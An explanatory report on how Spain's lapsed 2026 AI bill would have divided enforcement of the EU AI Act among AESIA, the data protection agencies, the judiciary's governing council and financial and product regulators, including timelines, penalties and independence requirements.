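# How Spain divides supervision of the EU AI Act between AESIA, the data protection agency and sectoral regulators

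## What does the EU AI Act require of Spain, and what is in force?

The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, sets common rules for artificial intelligence systems across the European Union. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and binds companies and public bodies in Spain directly, without needing a Spanish law to implement it first. The EU leaves most enforcement to its member states. Each must name the authorities that will inspect AI systems on its territory, and must write the rules under which those authorities punish offenders.

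The Spanish government founded the Spanish Agency for the Supervision of Artificial Intelligence (AESIA) in August 2023, almost a year before the EU adopted the Act. Spain still lacks a law that divides the supervisory work and sets the penalties. A government bill that reached parliament in June 2026 would have split the work between AESIA, the data protection agencies, the governing body of the judiciary, the financial supervisors and the regulators that already check product safety. The bill lapsed in October 2026, when the government called early elections, so the proposed split currently has no legal force.

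### Bans, high-risk systems and transparency duties

The Act classifies AI uses by the harm they could do, and Article 5 prohibits those in the highest category. The March 2025 press release *El Gobierno da luz verde al anteproyecto de ley*, from Spain's Ministerio para la Transformación Digital, gives examples: a chatbot that identifies gambling addicts and uses subliminal techniques to draw them into an online casino, an AI toy that encourages children to attempt dangerous challenges, and software that deduces people's politics or sexuality from their photos on social networks. The Act also prohibits scoring people on their social behaviour to refuse them a loan or a grant, and inferring employees' emotions to decide on promotion or dismissal.

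The Act allows high-risk AI systems but imposes strict duties on their providers. A system can be high-risk because it is a safety component of a product that EU law already regulates, such as a lift, a toy or a medical device (Annex I), or because of its use (Annex III). Annex III covers biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, credit and insurance, public benefits, policing, migration, courts and elections. Providers need, among other things, a risk management system, technical documentation, activity logs, controls on the system's data and a way for humans to oversee the system. The difference between the annexes matters for supervision because a lift already has a regulator, whereas software that ranks job applicants mostly has no product regulator.

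The tier below this carries transparency duties. People must know when they are dealing with an AI system, and anyone who publishes a deepfake must label it. The Act places few requirements on most other AI.

The Act takes its vocabulary from product safety law, which is why its main enforcers are called "market surveillance authorities". The preamble to the Spanish government's bill, *Proyecto de Ley Orgánica para el buen uso y la gobernanza* (Congreso de los Diputados, 2026), describes infringements of the Act as market infringements, separate from any breach of existing laws that a misuse of AI may also involve. Anabel Arias of the consumer federation CECU sees a limit in this product safety approach. She told de la Serna (2026), in *El reglamento europeo de IA llega a su aplicación general*, that the Act is technology regulation and does not protect rights in the way that the GDPR, the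 EU's data protection regulation, does.

The AI Act's duties take effect in stages. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of 8 July 2026, the "Digital Omnibus", postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028 (The National Law Review, "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force", July 2026). It also added bans on AI that produces sexual deepfakes of real people without their consent and on AI-generated child sexual abuse material. Spain had pushed for the sexual deepfake ban with French support, according to the Ministerio para la Transformación Digital (*El Gobierno aprueba el proyecto de ley que garantizará una supervisión humana*, 2026). The European Commission announced in December 2026 that the sexual deepfake ban had started to apply ("AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying").

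| Date | What applies from then on |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The original prohibited practices |
| 2 August 2025 | First rules for general-purpose AI models; the states' duty to name authorities and set penalties |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency duties |
| 2 December 2026 | The new bans on sexual deepfakes and AI-generated child abuse material |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk systems under Annex III |
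| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk systems under Annex I |

The European Commission defends the delay as a way to spare companies costs and legal uncertainty while the technical standards are unfinished. De la Serna points out that the controls on tools that can decide a job application, a benefit, a loan or a migration permit therefore do not yet apply. The delay also gives Spain more time, because most of the inspection work that the bill was meant to distribute does not begin until the end of 2027. The gap in Spanish law now matters mainly for the bans and transparency duties that need an enforcer.

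### What a member state has to set up

Article 70 of the Act requires each member state to have at least one notifying authority and at least one market surveillance authority. Notifying authorities approve and monitor the organisations that certify high-risk systems. Market surveillance authorities inspect AI systems, order corrections and, if national law allows, impose fines. One of the market surveillance authorities must also serve as the single point of contact for the EU and the public.

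The same article also sets duties on independence and resources, which parliament's documentation department summarised in August 2026 in a dossier with the same title as the bill, the Congreso de los Diputados' *Proyecto de Ley Orgánica para el buen uso y la gobernanza* (2026). The authorities must exercise their powers independently, and the state must give them adequate technical, financial and human resources. Every two years the state must report to the Commission on the authorities' money and staff and whether these are adequate. The Commission passes the report to the European AI Board, where the member states sit, and the Board can make recommendations. This puts mild pressure on governments by requiring them to document the figures.

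Article 99 also requires Spain to set its own rules on penalties, including the procedure, within the Act's ceilings and general principles. The Spanish bill adopted the European maximum of €35 million or 7% of turnover for the most serious cases and set a ceiling of €500,000 or 0.5% for the lightest. The government left general-purpose models out of the bill because the Commission supervises them itself.

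Article 70 does not require a state to concentrate supervision in one body or to do everything in one law. Germany passed an implementing law on 28 July 2026 that designates several authorities and sets fines. Ireland named its authorities by ministerial regulation in July 2025 but did not introduce a bill providing for penalties and a new AI office until June 2026.

### AESIA, the AEPD and the CGPJ

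*Real Decreto 729/2023* (2023), published in the BOE, Spain's official gazette, set up AESIA and gave it a statute. Parliament had already authorised the agency in the budget law for 2022 and again in a law on start-ups. AESIA has its own legal personality and budget, but it belongs to the digital ministry, and the Secretary of State for Digitalisation and Artificial Intelligence chairs its governing council. The digital ministry has four of the other seats, and the finance ministry, the industry ministry, AESIA's director and an outside expert have one each. AESIA is therefore not an independent administrative authority, the Spanish term for a public body that by law takes no instructions from the government.

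The decree's drafters worked from the Commission's proposal for the Act, which would have had every state select one "national supervisory authority". They designed AESIA to be that authority and supervise AI as a whole. The final Act requires at least one body of each type but allows more, and Spain's bill would give AESIA only part of the supervision.

The Spanish Data Protection Agency (AEPD) is an independent administrative authority that enforces the GDPR. It can already investigate and fine anyone who processes personal data unlawfully, whether or not they use AI.

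The General Council of the Judiciary (CGPJ) appoints, inspects and disciplines Spain's judges. It is a constitutional body separate from the government, and the bill would give it a role in supervising AI systems used in the administration of justice.

### The bill, from first draft to dissolution

The government approved the first draft under an urgent procedure on 11 March 2025 and opened it to public comment. Citizens, companies, civil organisations, judges and academics responded. The government then revised the draft but did not publish the new version, which the AEPD reviewed in its legal report 5/2026. The cabinet approved the final text on 26 May 2026, more than fourteen months after the first draft. It included a new chapter on the state's own use of AI, which the Ministerio para la Transformación Digital said responded to requests in the public comments.

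On 8 June the governing board of the Congreso de los Diputados, the lower house, sent the bill to the Committee on Economy, Trade and Digital Transformation. It was published on 12 June under the number 121/000096, with amendments due by 30 June. In August the bill was still in committee.

The AI bill lapsed when parliament was dissolved for the general election of 29 November 2026, according to González Senosiain (2026) in *La IA ya no está en el horizonte*. Prime Minister Pedro Sánchez announced the election on 5 October, and the dissolution decree took effect on publication the next day. Civio's *Estas son las leyes en tramitación que caen* (2026) counted 89 government bills and 220 other proposals pending at dissolution, more than 300 of which lapsed. El Plural's *La herencia recibida del 29-N* (2026) lists the survivors as two reforms of regional statutes, five initiatives from the regions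 and seven citizens' proposals.

The bill lapsed on 6 October 2026. A new government can resubmit the text, alter it or drop it, but parliament would have to start any new bill from the beginning. The bill is an organic law, a category that the Spanish Constitution reserves for matters such as fundamental rights and the electoral system, so any government will need an absolute majority in the lower house to pass it.

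### Can AESIA fine anyone today?

Some Spanish press coverage, such as El Plural's *España tiene un inspector de la IA con poder para multar* (September 2026), has assumed that AESIA has had full power to impose fines of up to €35 million since August 2025.

The government, however, argues in the bill's preamble that only a norm with the rank of a statute can define infringements, grade penalties and assign the power to impose them. The digital ministry repeated the point when the cabinet approved the bill, citing Law 40/2015, the general law on Spain's public administration. AESIA answers to that ministry, which had a strong incentive to present the agency as having full enforcement powers.

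Several articles of AESIA's statute mention sanctions. Article 4 assigns it inspection and sanctioning functions that EU rules confer on it, Article 10 has it supervise and "where appropriate" sanction in accordance with EU law, and Article 26 creates a department to prepare sanction cases. But the chapters on AESIA's purposes, powers and organs contain no list of infringements or scale of fines, and the remaining chapters deal with staff, management, budget and legal advice. More importantly, the statute is a royal decree, which the government adopts alone and which ranks below an act of parliament. These articles alone are therefore not enough to show that AESIA has the power to impose sanctions.

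The AI Act applies directly and names both the banned practices and the maximum fines, but it does not replace national rules on penalties. Article 99 requires member states to lay those down. The Act does not name AESIA either. A company fined by AESIA tomorrow would have an obvious ground of appeal and could cite the ministry's own press releases in support.

The date of August 2025 probably comes from one of these releases. In March 2025 the Ministerio para la Transformación Digital announced that fines for prohibited practices would be possible from 2 August 2025, "applying the penalty regime" of the draft law. The EU's provisions on penalties did apply from that date, but the Spanish penalty regime depended on a law that parliament never passed.

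Consistent with this reading, the law firm CMS reported in *AI laws and regulation in Spain* that AESIA had not yet imposed any sanctions, and neither had the AEPD, the financial supervisors, the CGPJ or the product safety bodies as AI supervisors. The guide is undated but probably comes from around early 2026, since it mentions guidelines that AESIA issued in December 2025 and still treats the bill as a draft. Parliament has passed nothing since then that would give these bodies the missing power.

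In the meantime, AESIA publishes guidance, and its statute lets it examine AI systems that public administrations use and issue binding reports on whether that use may continue. Its powers over private companies are weaker. The statute provided for non-binding reports until the European rules arrived, and the more specific powers that should have followed were in the bill.

### What the AEPD can do already

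Of the supervisory bodies, the AEPD currently has the strongest legal basis for acting, though not under the AI Act. The CADE Project's *Spanish Data Protection Agency clarifies its role in enforcing EU's AI act* summarises a statement the agency issued on 15 July 2025, a little over two weeks before the Act's penalty rules began to apply. Spain had not designated the AEPD as a market surveillance authority, but the agency stressed that it could already act against a prohibited AI system that infringed the right to data protection. It pointed in particular to the practices in Article 5, which include real-time remote biometric identification in public spaces. It also advised companies to prepare for the new duties and was assessing how much more staff, technology and money it would need.

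The AEPD's powers under the GDPR cover a good part of Article 5, since it is hard to categorise faces or score citizens without processing personal data. But the AEPD would be punishing a breach of the GDPR, using that law's tests and fines, and it can act only where personal data are involved. A toy that encourages children to attempt dangerous challenges may not collect any. In that case the ban still applies to the manufacturer, and authorities may be able to act under consumer or product safety law, but no Spanish authority has a clear power to fine the company for breaking the AI Act.

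## Which authority would supervise which AI system?

Under the bill, AESIA could have fined the maker of that toy. Article 5 of the text that the Congreso de los Diputados published in June 2026 makes AESIA responsible for enforcing the ban on exploiting people's vulnerabilities, including those related to age. The article also sets out which authorities supervise the AI Act's other bans and its high-risk uses.

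Which authority is responsible depends mostly on a system's purpose, and less on its technology or the company that built it. In the preamble, the government defends this decentralised model by citing expertise, but the AI Act also limited its options. The Act points financial systems towards financial supervisors and product software towards product regulators, and it requires special guarantees of independence from whoever supervises police, border, court and election systems. AESIA would supervise most of the remaining systems.

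In the table, "data protection agencies" means the AEPD and the regional authorities, each within its own remit. Three of Spain's 17 autonomous communities have a regional authority, according to CMS's *There are around 2,000 AI market surveillance authorities in the EU*.

| AI system or practice | Place in the AI Act | Authority | Provision of the bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulation, exploitation of vulnerabilities, social scoring, emotion recognition at work or in education | Art. 5(1)(a), (b), (c), (f): prohibited | AESIA | 5.2(a) |
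| Mass scraping of faces, biometric sorting by race, politics or sexuality | Art. 5(1)(e), (g): prohibited | Data protection agencies | 5.3(a) |
| Crime prediction from a person's profile alone, live biometric identification by police in public | Art. 5(1)(d), (h): prohibited, (h) with exceptions | CGPJ | 5.4(a) |
| Other biometric identification and categorisation | Annex III, 1(a), (b) | Data protection agencies; CGPJ for police and courts; AESIA for elections | 5.3(b), 5.4(b), third final provision |
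| Other emotion recognition | Annex III, 1(c) | AESIA; data protection agencies for borders and migration; CGPJ for police and courts | 5.2(b), 5.3(c), 5.4(b) |
| Critical infrastructure, education, employment | Annex III, 2 to 4 | AESIA | 5.2(c) to (e) |
| Public benefits, emergency calls | Annex III, 5(a), (d) | AESIA | 5.2(f) |
| Credit scoring | Annex III, 5(b) | Bank of Spain and CNMV, for the firms each supervises | 5.5, 5.6 |
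| Life and health insurance pricing | Annex III, 5(c) | DGSFP | 5.7 |
| Law enforcement | Annex III, 6 | CGPJ | 5.4(c) |
| Migration, asylum and borders | Annex III, 7 | Data protection agencies | 5.3(d) |
| Administration of justice | Annex III, 8(a) | CGPJ | 5.4(d) |
| Influence on elections and voters | Annex III, 8(b) | AESIA | Third final provision |
| Radio equipment | Annex I, section A, 6 | AESIA | 5.2(g) |
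| Other products in section A | Annex I, section A | Existing product regulators | 5.8 |
| Chatbots, deepfakes and other transparency duties | Art. 50 | AESIA | 5.2(h) |
| Anything else | Various | AESIA, unless the cabinet names another authority | 5.2(h), 5.9 |

The election rule differs from the others because the government wanted to put it in the electoral law. It would take effect only once AESIA had a new, more independent legal form.

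### Emotion recognition and face recognition

Suppose that four Spanish customers buy the same software, which estimates people's emotions from their faces and voices.

The first case is an employer who wants to know which staff are "unmotivated" or "stressed" and makes decisions about them on that basis. La Moncloa's *Buen uso y gobernanza de la IA*, the slides for the May 2026 cabinet meeting, gives this as an example of a prohibited system. Article 5(1)(f) of the AI Act bans emotion recognition at work and in education, except for medical or safety reasons, and Article 5.2(a) of the bill puts AESIA in charge of that ban. If the employer's system fell within the exception, it would be high-risk instead, and AESIA would still supervise it under Article 5.2(b) of the bill. The Labour Inspectorate would keep its separate powers under employment law.

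The ban covers only workplaces and education, so a shop that uses the software on its customers does not break it. The shop's system is high-risk under point 1(c) of Annex III, so AESIA would supervise it under Article 5.2(b). The shop must also tell customers that the system is analysing them. That transparency duty already applies, and AESIA would enforce it under Article 5.2(h).

If border officers use AI software to judge whether a traveller is telling the truth, the data protection agencies supervise that use under Article 5.3(c). The CGPJ is responsible under Article 5.4(b) if police use the software on a suspect.

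The national police also staff Spain's passport desks, so one force would answer to the AEPD for the first of these uses and to the CGPJ for the second. If its managers used the software to measure their own officers' motivation, they would be acting as an employer and would answer to AESIA. The software's maker would face three supervisors for one product. But only the private companies would risk a fine, because Article 39 limits the penalty for public bodies to a reprimand and orders to correct the problem.

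The AEPD would supervise ordinary private uses of face recognition. If data protection law allowed a supermarket to compare every visitor's face with a list of known shoplifters at all, the supermarket would be using a high-risk system and would answer to the AEPD under Article 5.3(b). The AEPD would also supervise face recognition at the border, under Article 5.3(d), and pursue companies that build a database by indiscriminately scraping faces from the internet, which the AI Act prohibits.

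Police who search recorded footage for a suspect would come under the CGPJ, through Article 5.4(b). They may scan a crowd live only under narrow exceptions to the ban in Article 5(1)(h) of the AI Act, which the CGPJ would also enforce, under Article 5.4(a). AESIA has a role in biometric identification only where someone uses it in an election. Systems that only confirm a user's claimed identity, such as those that unlock a phone or office door, are not high-risk, so the division of biometric systems does not cover them, though the GDPR still applies.

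### Credit scores and insurance prices

Article 74(6) of the AI Act makes financial supervisors responsible for the high-risk systems of the firms they oversee, if those systems are directly connected to a financial service. Member states may choose another authority (recital 158, *AI Act Documents*, artificialintelligenceact.eu). The Spanish government kept financial supervisors in charge of two uses, credit scoring and the pricing of life and health insurance.

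The Bank of Spain would supervise systems that assess whether an individual is likely to repay a debt, when a firm under its supervision sells or uses them, such as a bank deciding on a personal loan. The CNMV would do the same for the firms it supervises, such as an investment firm that lends to its clients. The DGSFP, the insurance supervisor inside the economy ministry, would supervise systems that assess individuals' risks and set their premiums in life and health insurance. The bill leaves out car and home insurance pricing because the AI Act does not class it as high-risk.

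AESIA would supervise a bank's use of AI to rank job applicants, since recruitment is not a financial service. It would also supervise a bank's use of AI to read customers' emotions while selling them a mortgage. Article 74(6) would ordinarily make the Bank of Spain the supervisor in the mortgage case, but the Act allows a state to depart from this rule if the authorities coordinate. Under Article 74, as published on activeMind.legal, bank supervisors that take part in the EU's joint system of banking supervision should also report to the European Central Bank, without delay, anything from their AI inspections that may matter for its own supervision of banks.

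The division works less well for credit scoring outside the financial sector. A mobile operator may score customers before selling them a phone in instalments, and a data company may sell scores to landlords. If neither the Bank of Spain nor the CNMV supervises the firm, Articles 5.5 and 5.6 do not cover it. AESIA is the natural alternative because it supervises the other essential services in point 5 of Annex III, but Article 5.2(f) excludes credit scoring from its list, whoever does the scoring.

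Two residual clauses would probably solve the problem. Article 5.2(h) makes AESIA responsible for systems subject to any AI Act obligation that Article 5 does not cover elsewhere. Where the law does not expressly provide for a situation, Article 5.9 lets the cabinet name an authority on a proposal from the Secretary of State for Digitalisation and Artificial Intelligence. AESIA is competent until the cabinet names one.

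A company under investigation could still object that Article 5 does cover credit scoring, since it mentions the subject three times, once to exclude it from AESIA's remit. The objection is not very strong, because accepting it would leave a high-risk use with no supervisor, and the government plainly excluded credit scoring to give it to the financial supervisors. Even so, a power to fine should not depend on an argument about residual clauses. Adding a few words to Article 5.2(f) to limit the exclusion to firms that a financial supervisor oversees would remove the doubt.

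If Article 5.9 applies, the cabinet could move a category of systems from AESIA to another authority without a vote in parliament. This power is useful when the EU adds a prohibition, as the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus, did for sexual deepfakes. It also gives the government considerable influence over who supervises what. The Secretary of State who would propose the change currently chairs AESIA's governing council.

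### Products and the bodies that certify them

For AI inside regulated products, the government proposed relying almost entirely on existing supervisors. Article 5.8 of its proposal assigns supervision to the authorities that already check those products under the EU laws listed in section A of Annex I to the AI Act. These laws cover products including toys, lifts, recreational boats, cable cars, pressure equipment, protective equipment, gas appliances and medical devices. For example, the Spanish medicines agency, AEMPS, already oversees medical devices, so it would also supervise the AI in a medical scanner.

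CMS considers divided supervision unavoidable because AI is becoming so entangled with products and services that no single body could supervise all of it. The firm counts around 2,000 market surveillance authorities across the EU, including the Greek recycling agency, and warns that so many bodies may interpret the same rules differently. Each can also demand the source code of a high-risk system under certain conditions, although CMS doubts that most of them could understand it.

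Radio equipment, which includes phones, routers and other devices that communicate by radio, is the exception to Article 5.8. The bill assigns high-risk AI in this equipment to AESIA. The Omnibus has since narrowed this task. A product no longer counts as high-risk if it needs outside certification solely because of risks unrelated to health and safety, such as radio interference. An AI feature that serves only convenience or performance also does not count as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger people or property.

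Article 3.2 excludes the authorities responsible for section B of Annex I, which covers products including cars, tractors, trains, marine equipment and aircraft. Most of the AI Act does not apply directly to these products. Instead, the EU is to write comparable requirements into each sector's laws, and the existing regulators will enforce them.

Machinery was still in section A when the cabinet approved the bill. In a summary that week, the law firm Linklaters grouped it with toys, vehicles and medical devices as products that would keep their existing supervisors. The Omnibus moved machinery to section B in July. The bill refers to the sections of the annex instead of listing products, so the move took the AI in a factory robot out of the bill's scope without any change to the Spanish text. The existing machinery regulators still supervise this AI, but under the EU's machinery law. The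 Commission must add the AI requirements to that law so that they apply by 2 August 2028.

Article 4 makes the Directorate-General for Artificial Intelligence, in the digital ministry, the notifying authority for the bodies that certify high-risk systems. ENAC, Spain's national accreditation body, would do assessment work for it, and the directorate-general could fine certifiers that broke the rules. The existing notifying authorities would continue for products in section A.

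The directorate-general's role is limited. The Omnibus notes that, among the uses in Annex III, only biometric systems can currently require an outside certifier. If police, immigration or asylum authorities plan to use such a system, Article 4.6 has the market surveillance authority certify it instead of an outside certifier. The CGPJ could therefore certify a police face-recognition system and later have to investigate whether that system complied with the Act.

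### What no Spanish authority would supervise

The Commission alone supervises general-purpose AI models, the large models that companies adapt for chatbots and many other systems. Article 3 of the Spanish bill lists providers of these models among those to whom the law applies, but the preamble excludes infringements that only the Commission can pursue. The preamble is the better guide, since a Spanish law cannot take over a power that EU law reserves to the Commission.

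The Commission's AI Office also has exclusive power to supervise some complete AI systems. Under Article 75 of the AI Act, as amended by the Omnibus, it supervises a system built on a general-purpose model if the same company or group developed both, as with OpenAI's ChatGPT. It also supervises AI that forms part of a very large online platform or search engine, such as an assistant inside a major social network.

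The first of these rules has exceptions. National authorities still supervise AI related to the products in Annex I, critical infrastructure and the administration of justice, as well as certain systems that police, border authorities and financial institutions themselves provide. Employment, education and elections are not among the exceptions, so if an AI company builds a recruitment tool on its own model, the AI Office supervises that company.

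Under the bill, AESIA would still supervise the employers who use the tool, because the AI Office's exclusive power covers users only when they are also the provider or belong to the same group. Similarly, if a private company sold the police a system running on the company's own model, the company would seem to fall under the AI Office, while the CGPJ would supervise the police force. AESIA would normally still supervise a Spanish start-up that builds a chatbot on another company's model.

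The European Data Protection Supervisor oversees AI that EU institutions and agencies use, including agencies in Spain such as the Intellectual Property Office in Alicante.

If a Spanish authority suspected a provider under the AI Office's control, it could send a reasoned request through the single point of contact. The AI Office would have four months to say whether it intended to act. It can inspect premises, impose fines up to the AI Act's ceilings and add periodic penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day a company fails to comply.

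These AI Office powers are in force, unlike the Spanish bill. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation introducing AI Office's exclusive competence* dates them from 2 August 2026, when the transparency duties also began to apply. The AI Office can therefore fine the maker of a global chatbot that fails to tell people they are talking to a machine. It cannot fine a Spanish company for the same omission if the company's chatbot runs on someone else's model, and the bill that would have let AESIA do so has lapsed.

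## Who should supervise AI used by police, in courts and in elections?

Article 74(8) of the AI Act requires each member state to name a data protection authority, or another body that meets the same conditions of independence, to supervise AI used by police, border authorities and courts, or by campaigns to influence voters. By contrast, the government could choose fairly freely who would supervise chatbots or recruitment software. In its legal report 5/2026 on the revised draft, the AEPD (2026) cites Article 74(8) when arguing about police AI and about its own independence from AESIA.

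The rule in Article 74(8) applies to the high-risk systems in points 6, 7 and 8 of Annex III, which cover law enforcement, migration and borders, and justice and democratic processes. It also applies to biometric systems used for any of these purposes. It does not cover prohibited practices, so states have more freedom to decide who enforces those bans. Supervision under the article must not affect judges' independence or interfere with their judicial work.

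### Why AESIA does not qualify

The conditions of independence come from Articles 41 to 44 of Directive (EU) 2016/680, the EU law on personal data in policing and criminal justice. Members of a supervisory authority may not seek or take instructions from anyone. They must be appointed through a transparent procedure for a term of at least four years, and can be dismissed only for serious misconduct or if they no longer meet the job's requirements. The authority must have its own staff and a separate public budget.

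The AEPD qualifies automatically because it is a data protection authority. AESIA belongs to the digital ministry, and the government appoints and can dismiss the Secretary of State who chairs its governing council. If AESIA investigated an opposition party for using a chatbot to win over undecided voters, the governing party's appointee would chair the investigating agency's council.

The AEPD distinguishes this strict test from the general duty of independence in Article 70, which applies to every AI supervisor. AESIA might meet the general duty if the ministry stayed out of individual cases, but that would not satisfy Article 74(8). In the second additional provision of its bill, the government promises a reformed AESIA with freedom from instructions, a transparent appointment procedure, fixed terms and a closed list of grounds for dismissal. These are largely the directive's conditions,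 so by promising them the government came close to admitting that AESIA does not yet meet them.

### How the division changed between drafts

The first draft of the law, the Ministerio para la Transformación Digital y de la Función Pública's *Anteproyecto de Ley para el buen uso y la gobernanza*, gave AESIA no role in supervising AI used by police, in courts or in elections. The later bill made AESIA the supervisor of AI used in elections and moved supervision of police AI from the data protection agencies to the CGPJ.

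| AI use | First draft | Revised draft | Bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crime prediction from a profile alone, live biometric identification by police | Data protection agencies | Data protection agencies | CGPJ |
| Other law enforcement systems (Annex III, 6) | Data protection agencies | Data protection agencies | CGPJ |
| Migration, asylum and borders | Data protection agencies | Not public | Data protection agencies |
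| Courts | CGPJ's data protection directorate | Probably the same directorate | CGPJ |
| Elections | Central Electoral Board | Not public | AESIA, after its reform |
| Face recognition in shops and other ordinary settings | AESIA | Not public | Data protection agencies |

The police entries for the revised draft come from the AEPD's report. The entry for courts comes from *Instrucción 2/2026, sobre la utilización de sistemas de inteligencia artificial* (2026), a set of rules for judges from the Consejo General del Poder Judicial (CGPJ). The instruction cites Article 5.7 of the March 2025 draft law, but the CGPJ was probably describing the revised draft, where Article 5 named the supervisors. The March 2025 version dealt with courts in Article 6.6 and did not assign biometric systems in courts to anyone, whereas the article the CGPJ describes assigns them to the CGPJ's data protection directorate.

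The first draft also divided enforcement of the general bans by setting. The Central Electoral Board would have dealt with a campaign that used prohibited manipulation techniques on voters. Under the bill, AESIA would enforce that ban everywhere, including in elections and against the police. Article 74(8) does not prevent this, since it covers only high-risk systems, but the first draft gave better protection against political influence.

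### Should the CGPJ supervise the police?

The AEPD asked the government not to give it the power to enforce the bans on crime prediction and live biometric identification, or to supervise the law enforcement systems in point 6 of Annex III.

The AEPD's argument begins with personal data. Organic Law 7/2021, which transposes Directive 2016/680, also amended the law on the judiciary so that the CGPJ and the Public Prosecutor's Office supervise data processing for judicial purposes, each through its own specialised unit. The AEPD is therefore not the only data supervisor in criminal matters. It argued that the reasons for giving criminal justice separate data rules and supervisors apply equally to AI that helps to prevent, detect or prosecute crime. It added that Article 74(8) of the AI Act permits separate supervisors for such AI, because it accepts authorities that are competent under the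 directive.

The AEPD is probably right that EU law allows Spain to choose the CGPJ, but its case for having the CGPJ supervise police systems is less convincing. The CGPJ and the Prosecutor's Office supervise data processing for judicial purposes, and much police work takes place before there is a court case, or without one. Organic Law 7/2021 leaves supervision of police data processing to the AEPD and the regional agencies. The AEPD bases its argument on how data in court proceedings is supervised, and doesn't explain why AI used by police should have the same supervisor.

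The bill has the CGPJ supervise two different kinds of system listed in point 6 of Annex III. Software that assesses the reliability of evidence does something close to a judge's work, while software that estimates a person's risk of becoming a victim of crime may only help the police decide whom to protect.

As a result, the police would answer to the CGPJ for an AI system and to the AEPD for the data in it. For software that estimates the risk that a man will attack his former partner again, the CGPJ would check accuracy, documentation and human oversight under the AI Act, while the AEPD would check whether the police held and used the personal data lawfully. If the software relied on records the police should have deleted, the CGPJ might find nothing wrong with the system while the AEPD ordered the police to stop using those records. The first draft avoided this split by giving the data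 protection agencies both tasks.

There is still a reasonable case for the CGPJ. A criminal investigation can pass from the police to a prosecutor and then to a court, and an AI system's output may be passed on with the file. Three bodies supervise the data along the way, but under the bill one authority would at least interpret the AI Act's rules for all three stages.

The AEPD had also suggested a role for the Prosecutor's Office, but the government left it out without explaining why. The reason may have been concern about the office's independence, since the government nominates the Prosecutor General.

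The preamble does not explain why supervision of police AI was transferred to the CGPJ either. It mentions the CGPJ only as supervisor of AI "for justice". But La Moncloa's slides for the May 2026 cabinet meeting also list law enforcement among the CGPJ's areas, so the transfer was not a drafting error.

A constitutional objection is harder to answer, because Article 122 of the Spanish Constitution requires an organic law to set the CGPJ's functions. The text that the Congreso de los Diputados published gives organic rank only to Article 21.3, Article 28 and the election clause. Article 5.4, which makes the CGPJ a market surveillance authority, would be ordinary law. It refers to the data protection chapter of the organic law on the judiciary, presumably to borrow a legal basis from it. That may be enough for AI in courts, but it is a weak basis for supervising police software, because the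 chapter concerns personal data in the administration of justice. A future government could avoid the dispute by giving Article 5.4 organic rank as well.

### Live face recognition without a Spanish authorisation law

The AI Act bans police from using live biometric identification in public spaces, except for a few purposes such as finding a missing person. Even for those purposes, police may use it only if national law authorises this and sets detailed rules. The rules must specify the purposes and crimes for which police may use it, and how they request permission.

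The first draft had a chapter on this. Administrative courts would have authorised each use for specific people, places and times. An annex listed every purpose and crime for which the AI Act allows such use, so that the government could later remove those it considered unacceptable in Spain.

The revised draft dropped the chapter but kept penalties for police who used the technology without authorisation. The AEPD objected that these penalties referred to national rules that did not exist, and recommended leaving them out until Spain wrote those rules. Article 1 of the bill does not list an authorisation scheme among the bill's purposes either. Unless another law created one, Spanish police could not rely on the exceptions, and the CGPJ would be enforcing a complete ban.

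### The CGPJ as supervisor and supplier of court AI

The choice of the CGPJ to supervise AI used in courts is easier to defend. Directive 2016/680 keeps ordinary data protection authorities from supervising courts in their judicial work. On 31 October 2024, more than four months before the first draft, the CGPJ asked to be the supervisor wherever AI could affect the administration of justice, with the stated aim of protecting judicial independence.

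The CGPJ already controls judges' use of AI to some extent. Under its January 2026 instruction, judges may use only AI tools provided by the CGPJ or the public administrations responsible for justice. Judges may use these tools to search for case law, organise files or prepare internal summaries and, under stricter conditions, to produce draft judgments. The judge remains solely responsible for the decision. These rules are in force and do not depend on the AI bill, because the CGPJ based them on the organic law on the judiciary.

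But the CGPJ also helps to create such tools. It says its documentation centre, CENDOJ, supports some of the administrations' projects for generating draft judgments. The instruction subjects the administrations' tools to quality control and audit by the CGPJ, but the same clause does not mention tools the CGPJ itself provides. Under the bill, the CGPJ could be both the provider of a high-risk system and the authority that inspects it.

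The first draft reduced this conflict by naming the CGPJ's data protection directorate as supervisor, but the bill names the whole council. The bill's reference to the data protection chapter suggests that the directorate would do the work, but current practice suggests otherwise. When the CGPJ assessed a project for draft judgments in the commercial courts, the directorate dealt with data protection and the council's Permanent Committee dealt with AI. Naming the directorate in Article 5.4 would partly separate the people who build the tools from those who inspect them.

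The protection for judges in Article 74(8) would also bind the CGPJ. It could order an administration to correct a search tool that missed relevant judgments, but it could not use its AI powers to review a ruling by a judge who had relied on that tool. The limit matters because the CGPJ also decides on judges' promotions and discipline.

### Elections: from the Electoral Board to AESIA

The first draft assigned supervision of AI used in elections to the Central Electoral Board, a permanent body of eight Supreme Court judges and five academics that oversees Spanish elections. The bill replaced the Board with AESIA. According to the AEPD, the revised draft neither amended the electoral law nor planned a reform of AESIA, so the government seems to have added both after sending that draft to the AEPD.

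The bill's preamble gives no reason for removing the Board and mentions no opinion from the Board or from the Council of State, the government's highest advisory body. One plausible reason is that the Board does not fully meet the directive's conditions, even though it is well protected from the government. Its members' terms are tied to each parliament's, so an early election can end them in less than four years. The Board also relies on parliament for its staff. In addition, it would have had to inspect software during campaigns, when it is busiest.

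AESIA would supervise AI systems intended to influence the result of an election or referendum, or how people vote. This would include a chatbot that tailors its arguments to each voter, but not a program that plans rallies or assigns volunteers, because voters are not directly exposed to its output.

To comply with Article 74(8), the bill's eighth final provision delays this clause until a law reforming AESIA takes effect, but the bill sets no date for that to happen. The preamble refers to adapting AESIA within six months, but the second additional provision, which would be binding, only requires the government to start the legislative process within that time.

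The provision does not specify what kind of body AESIA should become. It refers to Article 84 of Law 40/2015, which lists several types, including state agencies like the present AESIA and independent administrative authorities like the AEPD. The promised guarantees really fit only an independent authority, and creating one requires legislation with the rank of a statute. The government could therefore meet its six-month deadline and still wait years for parliament to act. The AI bill lapsed before parliament passed it.

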